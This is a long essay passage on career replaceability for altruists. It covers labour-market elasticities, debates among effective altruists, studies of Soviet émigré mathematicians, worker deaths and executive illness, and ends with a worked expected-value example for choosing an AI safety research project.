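A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre post pointed out that the argument for taking harmful jobs also gets weaker as more people follow it. If many good people became hitmen, they would leave gaps at charities that the displaced hitmen couldn't and shouldn't fill. This is a good reason not to recommend such careers to a whole movement, though it doesn't rule out a single exceptional case such as Schindler's. It applies equally to people who join a company building the most advanced AI because they think others would build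 it anyway.

### What is permitted and what does the most good

MacAskill said he was asking which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, not which one she is obliged to choose or has most reason to choose overall. These questions can have different answers. The surgeon who keeps her job although a better surgeon is waiting to replace her does less good than she could, but she is probably within her rights. The person who shoots at 11:59 and saves two lives has no right to do so, even though the outcome may be better.

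Another of Parfit's examples shows why altruists should still care about substitutes. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If you credit yourself with saving a quarter of the miners, you will stay, because 25 is more than ten. But if you go, 110 people will live instead of 100.

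Leaving the platform violates nobody's rights, so the presence of a fifth rescuer is enough to justify leaving. Tom's choice between charities doesn't violate anyone's rights either, so if the facts about the other applicants are clear enough, he can decide on that basis alone. George can't, because he would be helping to make weapons for use against people who never agreed to it. He could believe that taking the job would make the world slightly better and still consistently turn it down.

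## How many jobs one more worker adds

Tom wrongs nobody by turning down the charity's offer, but he still needs to know what his refusal would change. If charities like this one have a fixed number of posts, another applicant will get the job and as many people will work on the cause as if he had accepted. If charities hire more people when more good people are willing to work for them, the field will be slightly smaller without him. Tom has been assuming that the number of posts is fixed, as MacAskill did when he defended Sophie's job at the oil company. Economists have a standard way to check this assumption, and they usually find that one more willing worker adds between zero and one job.

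### The textbook answer

In a large field where employers compete for workers of about equal ability, employers can pay slightly less when one more person becomes willing to work at the going wage. At the lower wage, employers want more workers, but some people already in the field leave. The number of jobs the newcomer adds depends on how strong the first response is compared with the second.

*Elasticity* measures how strong they are. If the wage falls by 1%, employers want e_d% more workers, where e_d is the elasticity of demand, and e_s% of the existing workers leave, where e_s is the elasticity of supply. Suppose the field employs L people and the wage falls by a small fraction x. Employers then want e_d × x × L more workers, and e_s × x × L people leave. The wage stops falling when the newcomer, minus the people who leave, exactly fills the new posts:

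1 − e_s × x × L = e_d × x × L.

So x × L = 1 ÷ (e_s + e_d), and

jobs added = e_d × x × L = e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d).

For example, suppose 10,000 translators earn $40,000 a year and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1. One more translator lowers the wage by 0.005%, or $2 a year, and adds 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 jobs, so for every two people who join, one other translator leaves. If supply is three times as elastic as demand, one more translator adds only 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.25 jobs, because translators respond more to the lower wage than agencies do. Only the ratio matters, so elasticities of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same answer as 3 and 1. The new translator adds no jobs if agencies would hire exactly 10,000 translators at any wage, and one full job if no translator would ever leave over pay.

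One more translator can add half a job on average, even though no agency will create half a post because translators have become $2 cheaper. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, whom MacAskill and Todd had asked to look into the economics, explained why in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). Employers ignore most tiny changes because adjusting to them costs more than it saves, but the changes add up, and eventually one more applicant leads an employer who was already close to hiring to hire. Suppose agencies create 500 posts for every 1,000 extra translators, but do it all at once when the thousandth arrives. A translator who has no idea where she comes in the sequence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing about all 500 jobs, so she should expect to add 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 jobs. If she does know something, for instance that every agency has just frozen hiring for two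 years, she should base her estimate on that instead.

### Estimates for different kinds of work

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought there was no single answer for all jobs, and offered tentative estimates for four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Jobs added by one more willing worker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a cap on places, such as barristers in Britain | Close to 0 | More qualified people want the places than can have them |
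| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers have skills that other industries want, so they leave easily |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers care about the job, so few leave when pay falls |
| Highly specialised organisations, such as GiveWell | Close to 1 | Employers can't find enough suitable people |

The number of jobs one more worker adds can change during a career. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors, so a student who gets into medical school adds almost no doctors. Once she qualifies, she enters a more ordinary job market, where O'Keeffe-O'Donovan guessed that she adds about half a job by staying. Replaceability is therefore a better reason for not applying to medical school than for giving up medicine ten years later. Such caps may be common. In 2006, 29% of American workers needed a licence from a government agency, and they earned about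 15% more than similar workers without one, which suggests that licences keep people out.

The estimate for charities can be reproduced by assuming a fixed wage budget. A 1% fall in pay then lets a charity hire about 1% more people, so e_d is about 1. One more worker adds 1 ÷ (1 + e_s) jobs, which is more than half a job if e_s is below 1. However, this assumes that the charity pays less when more people want to work there. Many charities have set pay scales, and forty people applied for Tom's job at the salary on offer. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's own analysis implies that a newcomer adds no jobs where something holds pay above the level at which the market would balance, as in Asian garment factories with a binding minimum wage, where more people want work than the factories will hire. If thirty of Tom's forty rivals could have done the job, his charity looks more like those factories than like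 the charity in the table.

These estimates are based on very little data. To measure demand for a kind of worker, an economist needs an event that changes how many people want the job and affects nothing else, and such events are rare. The best-known studies cover whole economies, where a 1% change in pay changes employment by between 0.13% and 0.45%. They mostly measure whether people work at all, and it is much easier to change industry, as a banker does by becoming a consultant. Studies of particular jobs give very different results. For the supply of nurses to a single hospital, Sullivan (1989) estimated an elasticity of 1.3 to 3.8, while Staiger and colleagues (2010) estimated about 0.1. If e_d were 1, an extra nurse would add 0.21 jobs at the top of Sullivan's range and 0.91 at Staiger and colleagues' estimate. Tom is unlikely to find any study of the market he is about to enter.

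The number of jobs added also doesn't measure how much good is done. Employers might respond to cheaper labour by giving their existing staff longer hours, which the formula doesn't count. And an extra job does only as much good as one *more* worker achieves. Lewis's updated estimate was that one more British doctor would save about seven lives, before he allowed for wealth and other factors, so half an extra doctor would save three or four.

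### Threshold hiring

Some employers don't seem to have a fixed number of posts. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who earn money to give it away. It hires everyone who meets its standard, which he called threshold hiring. A new trader there doesn't take a job from anyone else, and without her the firm would have one fewer trader. Kuhn conceded that it might be more rational to spend more on recruitment. But he thought that good scientists and engineers were so scarce that higher pay might not attract many more, and that firms with large profit margins can afford to be a little irrational. He based this on his experience in software and finance, which he described as highly anecdotal.

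If Kuhn is right, a person who joins a harmful firm of this kind helps it do more harm, and "someone else would do it" is false. He also gave the fraction e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d), but used it for workers' share of the gains, not the number of jobs added. He thinks threshold hiring amounts to infinitely elastic demand, which makes the fraction 1.

Christiano replied in a comment that something must determine the hiring threshold. Suppose Jane Street hires everyone who would earn the firm more than they cost, including Sophie. Some of the profitable trades she finds would otherwise have gone to rival firms, so the next borderline applicant is worth slightly less to all of them. A year later, a rival turns down somebody it would once have hired, so the industry has grown by less than one person even though Jane Street has grown by one. Christiano argued that this is how the ordinary economic model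 looks from inside a single firm. People he had spoken to in finance broadly agreed that the work has diminishing returns across the industry.

So Kuhn could be right about the firm and Christiano about the industry. Kuhn's answer matters more if Sophie is worried about one particularly unscrupulous company, and Christiano's if she is worried about trading in general. The number of jobs added also depends on how fast the employer is growing. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd described a start-up that could eventually employ 1,000 people but has only 50, because its managers can't recruit any faster. A good applicant adds nearly a whole worker until the company reaches its natural size. That may take several years, which is about as long as people usually stay in a job.

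Kuhn also argued that nobody can work out precisely what would have happened without a given worker, since employers struggle to judge applicants and applicants don't know what others earn. Christiano agreed that many, perhaps most, appeals to replaceability by effective altruists make the analysis worse. But he didn't see why this uncertainty was a reason to assume that one more applicant means one more worker. He would start from the simple economic answer and depart from it only with a clear reason. Todd, in the same discussion, put that answer at 0.2 to 0.8 jobs for each extra worker in an ordinary market.

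### Why you might matter even if somebody replaces you

Christiano had already worked through the problem in January 2013, in a series of increasingly complicated answers. He began with the direct effects of a job, then considered the reply that somebody else would do it, and then brought in elasticities. He thought that supply is very elastic in most industries, because people move when their pay falls. On this view, taking a job barely changes how much of that work gets done, and the money is what matters.

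But the person you displace takes another job and displaces somebody else, and so on through the economy. Nobody can trace the whole chain, but Christiano suggested that the overall result is roughly the same whichever job you take, as if you had gone straight to the work that pays best for somebody with your skills. On this view, an accountant who wants to help a hospital does no more for it by working there than by working for a casino. If she takes the hospital job, an accountant with no preference between the two goes to the casino instead, and both places have as many accountants as if she had chosen the casino.

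The argument fails if no accountant is indifferent between the two jobs. If the hospital pays $10,000 less and every other accountant who could do both jobs prefers the casino, she gives the hospital an accountant it wouldn't otherwise have had. Christiano concluded that people who choose jobs for altruistic reasons slightly change what the workforce as a whole is willing to do, and so which jobs get done. He wasn't sure that the later steps were sound, and asked people who knew more economics to correct him. His conclusion fits the advice to do what nobody else would do. It also explains why altruists may do better to look at worse-paid jobs than at popular ones with the same title.

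### Why 80,000 Hours withdrew its simple version

In 2015 Todd apologised for the simple version that 80,000 Hours had sometimes given, explaining that people had used it to dismiss both the harm they would do in finance and the good they would do at a charity. But even if a worker's real impact is half as large as it looks, someone in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

Suppose again that an engineer's work at the oil company leads to 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which would cost $50 a tonne to prevent elsewhere. If Sophie's arrival adds half an engineer to the industry, she is responsible for 5,000 extra tonnes. Preventing them would cost $250,000, two and a half times what she planned to give away. Even at 0.2 jobs, the bottom of Todd's range, the cost would be $100,000, her whole donation. The emissions figure is invented, but the example shows that MacAskill's argument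 works only if the number of added jobs is very close to zero.

Todd also said that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or only somebody much worse. He said most people confused the visible good they did with the difference they made, but the full correction took too long to explain, so 80,000 Hours sometimes gave a short version that misled people differently. He then delayed the apology because he wanted to write a proper analysis first. By 2015 he thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the argument.

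He outlined such an analysis in 2020, in his conversation with Koehler and colleagues. To find how much of a worker's visible impact is really hers, he would consider four things:

- diminishing returns;
- how many jobs she adds, given supply and demand;
- how much better she is than her pay suggests, as when a hospital pays all its surgeons alike;
- what the people she displaces do next.

For supply and demand, he guessed that the correction averages about 0.5, which Koehler said sounded "suspiciously convenient". He also thought that the best candidate for a job might well do twice as much good as the runner-up, even when hundreds had applied. If ability varies as widely as he suspected, the gaps are largest at the top. When a candidate does twice as much good as her substitute would, at least half of the good she does would not have happened without her, however easily the employer could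 have filled the post.

Todd advised people to think more about whether the organisation does important work and whether they would be good at the job. He thought that halving one's impact was a small correction compared with the other uncertainties, and hard to estimate. This advice is sensible for someone choosing between two similar charities, since the same correction applies to both. But an average of 0.5 can include some jobs where the figure is near 0 and others where it is near 1. That difference matters to someone choosing between the bar and a fast-growing organisation that can't find staff.

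### Following displacement down the line

Even when a newcomer adds no jobs, she may improve a field by being better than the person she keeps out. But the person kept out is rarely the next candidate for the newcomer's post. If the head of a research institute leaves, her deputy may take over, a senior researcher may become deputy, and an applicant the institute once rejected may get the most junior job. The loss from the head's departure is spread over all these steps.

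To calculate it, rank everybody in a field by talent, t₁ for the best, t₂ for the next, and so on. Rank the jobs too, so that m₁ is the number by which the best job multiplies its holder's talent. If there are M jobs and the best person leaves, everyone below her moves up one place, and the field loses

(t₁ − t₂) × m₁ + (t₂ − t₃) × m₂ + … + (t_M − t_M₊₁) × m_M.

Someone who compares herself only with the next candidate leaves out every term after the first. Suppose Priya is the best person in two fields, with a talent of 100 in each, and all the jobs are equally productive. The small field has three jobs and four people, who score 100, 80, 60 and 40. The large field has 12 jobs and 13 people, who score 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 40. If Priya stays out of either field, everybody else moves up, the person who scores 40 gets the last job, and the field loses 60 points. That loss is the sum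 of three 20-point gaps in the small field and 12 five-point gaps in the large one. If she counted only the gap between herself and the next person, she would wrongly conclude that she was far more useful in the small field.

A quicker method is to compare Priya with the *replacement-level worker*, the person only just good enough to get a job in the field. Without Priya, that is the person who scores 40, so this method gives the right answer of 60. Baseball statisticians similarly estimate how many more games a team wins with a player than with the substitute it would call up. The method is less accurate when some jobs matter more than others. If the three jobs in the small field multiply talent by 3, 2 and 1, the true loss is 20 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 120. The next-candidate method gives 20 × 3 = 60, and the replacement-level method gives 60 × 3 = 180.

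One participant in the debate tested these methods by simulating career choices. The simulation gave each person in two fields a random level of talent and each job a random level of importance, then put the most talented people in the most important jobs. It picked one employed person from each field at random to represent somebody who could enter either, and recorded which field each method would recommend. It repeated this 10,000 times for each of four scenarios. The table shows how often each method recommended field A, which always had 1,000 people and 100 jobs.

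| Field B | Own output only | Next candidate | Replacement-level worker | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same as field A** | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| **Same size, but less talented people** | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| **Equal talent, but 100 people and 10 jobs** | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| **Equal talent, but 200 people for 100 jobs** | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

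When field B was a tenth of the size, the full calculation chose each field about equally often. The next-candidate method chose the large field only 26% of the time, for the same reason that Priya overrated the small one. Counting only a person's own output did badly in other scenarios, where field A had more talented people or more competition for its jobs. Workers in field A produced more in those scenarios, but the people they kept out would have produced more too.

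The replacement-level method came close to the full calculation every time. That is weaker support than it seems, because the percentages show how often each method chose field A, not how often it made the right choice. In two of the four scenarios, tossing a coin would also have come close to the full calculation. The results depend on several assumptions too:

- Talent and the importance of jobs both follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few values are far above the rest.
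- Employers always recognise the best people and give them the best jobs.
- Everybody moves up as soon as somebody leaves.
- People without jobs in either field achieve nothing.
- The number of jobs never changes, and both fields' problems matter equally.

The author warned that the code might contain mistakes, and gave only a 15% chance that altruists would do noticeably more good by using the replacement-level method. It is also unclear how broadly to define the field. The person who only just gets hired to study wild animal welfare may be much better or much worse than the person who only just gets hired in animal welfare generally. Still, the sum above shows the weakness of the next-candidate method without relying on the simulation. Anyone drawn to a tiny field because the runner-up is far behind should check how far behind the person who only just gets hired in the larger field would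 be.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union was an unusually good test of what happens when excellent people enter a field with few new posts. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), traced 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States, which already had about 29,000 active mathematicians. Between 1992 and 2008 the newcomers published an average of 27 papers each, compared with about seven for the Americans.

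American universities added few jobs for them. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in mathematics departments that granted PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, and it fell in the leading departments. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all refused. In the formula, this means demand was close to perfectly inelastic.

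The Soviet Union had kept its mathematicians isolated for decades, so they had specialised in different subjects from the Americans. They wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans in fields that many newcomers entered with Americans in fields that few entered. After 1992, someone whose earlier work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year, relative to someone whose work was unrelated to it. That is about 2.2 papers over 17 years, or a third of the average American's output. Few people matched the pattern perfectly, so the loss was smaller for most.

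The losses fell heavily on the young. Among people who had first published after 1980, those at universities that went on to hire an émigré were about ten percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, while older colleagues were no more likely to move. Those who left such universities tended to end up at much less productive ones. Mathematicians in Soviet-style fields also became more likely to stop publishing, especially in the first ten years of their careers. Some became analysts on Wall Street. In the simulation, by contrast, the least talented people always lose their places. A university can't easily dismiss a mediocre professor with tenure, so it may turn away a promising young mathematician instead.

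To see whether American mathematics had grown, Borjas and Doran used two methods to predict how many papers existing American mathematicians would have published if the Soviets had never come.

| Papers a year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted without the Soviets** | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| **Published by Americans** | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| **Published by émigrés in America** | 371 | 433 |
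| **Difference between actual total and prediction** | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran concluded that the émigrés had mostly filled a gap left by Americans who published less. The shorter period supports this well, because its margin of error, from about 610 fewer papers a year to 140 more, rules out all 371 émigré papers being additional. The longer period is much less clear, since its range, from about 40 fewer to 610 more, includes both no growth and the émigrés' entire output. If each émigré had taken the place of an average American, about three-quarters of the émigrés' papers would have been extra, or some 325 a year. That is close to the 284 in the table, so over the longer period the émigrés may have raised the field's output while adding few people to it.

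Space in journals was limited too, not just posts. Borjas and Doran repeated the comparison in 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published more in international journals. A French mathematician could lose a place in a journal to somebody who had never left Moscow. An altruist who joins a research field may likewise displace other people's papers, even if her university creates a new post for her. Readers may still gain if her papers are better. Citations to American mathematics rose slightly overall once the émigrés' work was included, though the increase wasn't statistically significant either.

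The Soviet case is extreme because many experienced researchers arrived within a few years and worked mostly in a few subjects. Universities can more easily plan for a steady trickle of new graduates. But the losses were no smaller ten or fifteen years later, perhaps because academics who stop publishing for a few years rarely return to academia.

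## What deaths and departures show about how hard people are to replace

The Soviet mathematicians show what can happen when good people join a field, but how hard people are to replace depends on what happens when they leave. That is harder to study, because people usually leave for reasons connected with their work. Suppose a bookkeeper notices that her firm is running out of money and finds another job, and the firm goes bankrupt three months later. Her departure didn't cause the bankruptcy, but someone who only compared the firm before and after she left might think it did. If the firm had instead dismissed her for being bad at her job, it might have done better without her, but we would learn little from that about the effect of losing a competent bookkeeper.

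Studying sudden deaths mostly avoids this problem. A stroke or a car crash is about as likely to kill somebody at a thriving firm as at a failing one, so economists can compare employers that lost a worker with similar employers that didn't. Employers can't prepare for a sudden death, so it probably harms them more than a departure with notice.

### Deaths in small German firms

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study 33,983 workers who died between 1980 and 2008. All were under 65, worked full time, and had gone five years without a hospital stay or a long period of sick leave. Their firms were small, with 14 employees on average, because the effect of one death is hard to detect in a large firm. The researchers matched each worker who died with one who didn't, of the same age, sex and education, with similar pay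 and in a firm of the same size. The two groups of firms had developed in the same way until the deaths.

In the year after a death, the firm hired on average 0.40 more people than its counterpart, and in the next two years it hired 0.23 and 0.08 more. It was 0.34 workers short after the first year and 0.12 short after the second, and from then on any shortfall was too small to detect. The extra hires add up to only about 0.7 of a person because some of the workers who died would have left anyway, as 13% of the comparison workers did within a year and 43% within five.

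So these firms did find somebody, usually within two years. The records don't show output or profits, so Jäger and colleagues inferred the cost from what happened to the dead workers' colleagues. In the year after the death, the colleagues' pay rose by €187, or about 0.7%, and they became 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay. The inference runs as follows:

1. A firm that has lost a worker can make up its numbers by hiring more people or by persuading more of its existing staff to stay.
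2. If each extra hire cost no more than the last, the firm would simply hire somebody and would have no reason to pay its existing staff more.
3. The German firms did pay their existing staff more.
4. Therefore, hiring gets more expensive as a firm does more of it, and what the firm spends on keeping people gives an idea of how expensive.

Over five years, the firms paid each colleague an average of €534 extra, and each stayed about eight days (0.022 years) longer. Keeping one worker for one more year therefore cost

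€534 ÷ 0.022 ≈ €24,300,

or a little less than a year's pay. A fuller model puts the cost of replacing a worker at between 65% and 278% of annual pay. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more because they worked longer hours.

These figures depend heavily on the model. Jäger and colleagues had to assume how strongly a firm's customers respond to its prices, and chose a value that gave sensible results. A value that fits other estimates for German firms would raise the replacement cost to 440% of annual pay, but it would also imply that new workers earn minus €63,000 a year. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining (2022) put the cost at about two years' pay, or about one year's if colleagues were working longer hours. The simple calculation is probably the best guide, and it suggests that a small firm loses about a year's pay when a worker dies.

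That is far more than employers usually report. Surveys that Jäger and colleagues cite put the cost of hiring and training somebody at about one month's pay. Employers can easily add up their spending on advertisements and courses, but they may overlook a newcomer's slow first months or the risk that she is wrong for the job.

An altruist should count some of these costs differently from an employer. After a death, firms paid new workers €427 a year more than they otherwise would have, partly because they hired older and more experienced people. When a firm pays a higher wage for the same work, the worker gains what the owner loses, but nobody gains from the weeks spent on interviews or the orders that go out late in the meantime.

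The model's replacement costs were about twice as high where relatively few local workers had the dead person's occupation, though the pay differences behind this estimate were not statistically significant. When a manager died, colleagues' pay seemed to fall instead of rising, especially for those in other occupations. This estimate is also imprecise, but it would make sense if good managers make their colleagues more productive, since the firm would then have less reason to keep those colleagues after the manager dies.

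Jäger and colleagues left out charities and government bodies and followed only firms that stayed in business throughout, so any firm destroyed by a death is missing from their results. The study can't show how often an organisation collapses when it loses the one person who understands it, which is what programmers worry about when they work out a project's truck factor.

To work out a project's truck factor, you can list its parts and who understands each, then count the people in the smallest group whose departure would leave more than half of the parts with nobody who understands them. Suppose a project has ten parts. Only Ana understands four of them, Ana and Ben understand three, and only Cho understands the last three. If Ana leaves, four parts have nobody, and the project can continue with difficulty. If Ana and Ben both leave, seven parts have nobody, so the truck factor is two.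 If Ana taught her four parts to someone other than Ben, losing her and Ben would leave only three parts with nobody.

The truck factor counts people but doesn't measure how long recovery would take. Beth's database has the same truck factor whether Anne's successor would need a week with her notes or a year without them, so a small charity should also consider how long it would take to replace someone.

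### Hard to replace, with forty applicants waiting

A charity may truthfully tell 80,000 Hours that it would rather turn down a large donation than lose someone it hired last year, and still receive forty good applications for its next post. Both can happen because the charity has already found and trained the employee and learned that she is good. Any of several applicants might have become just as valuable if the charity had hired and trained them instead.

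Suppose a charity has offered Tom a job. Once trained, he would do 100 units of good a year there, and the runner-up would do 96. Either would do half as much in the first year. If Tom leaves without warning after a year, the post stays empty for three months, and then someone as good as the runner-up starts, also doing half as much in the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
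| **Tom takes the job and stays** | 50 | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| **Tom turns the job down** | 48 | 96 | 96 | 240 |
| **Tom takes the job and leaves after a year** | 50 | 36 | 84 | 170 |

If Tom turns the offer down, the charity loses 10 units over three years. If he accepts and then leaves, it loses 80 compared with his staying. So Tom can be easy to replace on the day of the offer and hard to replace a year later, even though he is only slightly better than the runner-up throughout. An employer that puts a high value on a recent hire may largely be thinking of the 80 units it would lose if he left, but an applicant deciding whether to accept needs to know the 10 it would lose if he declined.

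The last row also shows that the charity would have been 70 units better off if Tom had never joined. So people who expect to leave soon should think hard before taking a job that needs long training, especially if the runner-up would stay.

A worker can be hard to replace even when there are many applicants. Jäger and colleagues found that after a death at a German firm, coworkers' pay rose, if anything, by more where unemployment was high, which suggests that firms there found the death no easier to cope with. One explanation they mention is that when many people are out of work, a firm receives more applications from people who don't suit the job, and has to spend longer finding someone who does. If 25 of Tom's forty rivals had applied to every job they saw that week, the charity would still have had to read their letters.

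The losses from replacing people also matter to groups that divide their work by comparative advantage. Aisha and Bruno do 14 units of good a year if she manages the malaria charity and he does the research, but 11 the other way round. If they are already in the wrong jobs and each would lose half a year's output while learning the new one, swapping would lose (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 units, which the extra 3 units a year would take more than two years to make up. The swap would still be worthwhile if both planned to stay for ten years. But a group should take more care over who starts in which job than over moving people later, and it should count the loss from each vacancy when one move leads to three others, as Wiblin's move to 80,000 Hours did.

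### Chief executives in hospital

Most absences are temporary, unlike deaths. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied what happens to a firm when its chief executive is in hospital. Using records of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, they compared each firm's results in years when the same chief executive spent more or less time in hospital. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of the average. Firms also invested less and became more likely to get into financial trouble. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers were in hospital.

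Illness is less random than a car crash. The stress of running a failing firm might make a chief executive ill, or she might put off an operation until business is slow. Bennedsen and colleagues checked for this by looking only at conditions that doctors don't attribute to stress, and then only at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. Chief executives might also leave hospital sooner when business is good, so the researchers used how often each condition leads to a long stay nationwide. The results held up in each check.

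These people were away from work for longer than their ten days in hospital. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never in hospital. If chief executives are similar, a ten-day stay means missing at least 32 extra working days, or about an eighth of the year. At that rate, a year-long absence would cost the firm nearly half of its profits. But no sensible board would leave the job undone for a year, and Bennedsen and colleagues saw no unusual hiring or firing of senior managers around these illnesses. The study mostly measures how much a firm loses when it goes without someone for a while, which can be a lot even if the firm could replace that person quite well.

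The effects were larger in family firms, firms without a board, and fast-growing firms. A plausible reason is that nobody else in such firms has the authority or knowledge to make decisions. Bennedsen said in a summary by his business school, INSEAD (2020), that the results suggest where succession and contingency plans might help most. He didn't test whether firms with such plans lost less. A founder who wants to be replaceable should probably give a colleague the authority to sign cheques and hire people before she falls ill, as well as written instructions for doing so.

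### What a star scientist's collaborators lose

The German and Danish studies measure losses inside a single firm. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) looked for losses among scientists' coauthors, most of whom ran their own laboratories. They identified 112 eminent life scientists in America who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 57 on average, and traced 5,267 of their coauthors at medical schools. They matched nearly all of these coauthors with similar scientists who had written papers with an eminent scientist who was still alive.

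After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%, with papers in widely cited journals counting for more. The fall became clear only after three or four years, and output never recovered. It was smaller, but still significant, when the study left out papers written with the star, so the coauthors' output of other work fell too. Each star had 47 of these coauthors, so their combined loss, which a count of the star's own papers would leave out, was as large as if two to four average coauthors had stopped publishing.

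The reason the coauthors' output fell matters to an altruist. If the star had mainly helped them win grants, other scientists would presumably win those grants after her death, and research as a whole might not suffer. Azoulay and colleagues therefore checked whether output fell further when the star had sat on panels that award grants, or had been central to the network of leading scientists. They found no significant difference in either case. The fall was larger for coauthors who worked on similar subjects to the star, which suggests that they lost a source of ideas. Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion, since a star can do favours that leave no record.

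Former students of the stars seemed to lose less than other coauthors, though the difference was not statistically significant. This would fit the idea that teaching makes a person easier to replace. But the study could include only former students who had become professors, who may have needed the stars least.

### Who comes in afterwards

People outside the star's circle responded quite differently. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. About half died after a long illness and most of the rest died suddenly. The study divided their work into 3,076 narrow subfields, using an algorithm that groups papers by their words and subject keywords. It then compared these with 31,142 subfields in which other stars were still alive.

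After a star died, her collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The collaborators' fall looks larger than in the earlier study partly because it covers only the star's own subfields, and some of them may have moved on to other subjects. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes together come to roughly

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5%.

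The study's direct estimate of the overall change is 5.2%, though it is too imprecise to rule out no change at all.

Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere and seldom cited the star. They were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that the stars had deliberately kept these scientists out, since only three of the 452 stars had sat on a panel awarding government grants in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. The prospect of competing with somebody so eminent seems to have been enough to put outsiders off, since they mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Azoulay and colleagues treated this explanation as tentative, because such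 subfields may differ in other ways.

The study doesn't show that science gains when an eminent scientist dies. Its counts exclude the star's own papers, so the 5% doesn't subtract the work she would have done had she lived. The newcomers also came from other subjects, which presumably got less of their time. And the results come from the life sciences, where researchers work in many small and fairly separate subfields. A field with only six people might not attract anyone new.

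Still, the results give some support to the argument that senior academics should make way for newcomers. But if outsiders stay away because they expect to lose an argument with a famous professor, she could try something less drastic than retiring, such as inviting them to her conferences or saying publicly which of her own conclusions she is least sure of. For most workers, though, the disruption of replacing them is a reason not to step aside. A surgeon who resigns so that somebody 2% better can take over may leave her hospital short of a surgeon for months, and her replacement's better work could take years to make up for the gap.

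The study is also relevant to the advice to do what nobody else would do. If a dominant expert's reputation has kept other people out of a subject, the questions that don't interest her may be badly neglected, even though the subject looks well covered. An altruist who has fresh ideas and can tolerate criticism might do a great deal of good by working on those questions while the expert is still alive.

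Advice to teach needs a small qualification, because a professor who trains ten loyal followers may make herself easy to replace but also make her field harder to change. Fewer outsiders seemed to enter subfields where the remaining scientists were a close group who often wrote papers together, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Would a manual have helped?

These studies suggest that losing a worker is costly, but they don't show how much of that cost an altruist can prevent, because none of them randomly assigned workers to write manuals or train their colleagues. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that Anne should document her database assumed that replacing her would cost $10,000. If she earns $50,000, the German range puts the cost between $32,500 and $139,000. If the true cost is in the upper half of that range, notes that prevented even a third of it would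 save more than $10,000.

But some of what people know never gets into their notes. The 112 stars had published an average of 139 papers each, and few people leave a fuller written record, yet their coauthors still produced less without them. The papers recorded what the stars had found, but perhaps not which of their colleagues' later ideas they would have advised dropping.

A chain of clinics could test this directly by choosing half of its branches at random, paying the staff there to write manuals and train deputies, and then comparing how many appointments each branch missed in the months after somebody left. Nadia can try a rougher version herself. She could take a fortnight's holiday with her phone off, ask her colleagues to write down every question they can't answer, and add the answers to the manual when she gets back.

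## Choosing an AI safety research problem

Nadia can find out how replaceable she is by taking a holiday, but a researcher choosing a problem has no such test because she can't see what her field would have solved if she had worked on something else. AI safety research is work to stop AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, for example by deceiving their users or acting outside human control. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers only the technical part, so it leaves out deliberate misuse, law and policy. Much of this work has a deadline, since a solution is far less useful once companies have released the systems that needed it.

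### Would somebody else solve it in time?

Suppose Ines, a researcher, is choosing between two projects. For each of them,

added value = value if solved × her chance of success × chance that nobody else succeeds in time.

Project A is worth 100 if solved, and Ines has an even chance of solving it, but there is only a 10% chance that nobody else will. Project B is worth 40, she has a 30% chance, and there is a 90% chance that nobody else will solve it. So

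A: 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5

B: 40 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 10.8.

Ines should choose B, although it is harder and worth less than half as much as A. But if the chance that nobody else solves A is 30%, A adds 15 and is the better choice. The two projects add equal value when that chance is 10.8 ÷ 50, or about 22%. She can't measure the chance to the nearest per cent, but she may be able to judge whether it is clearly above or below one in five.

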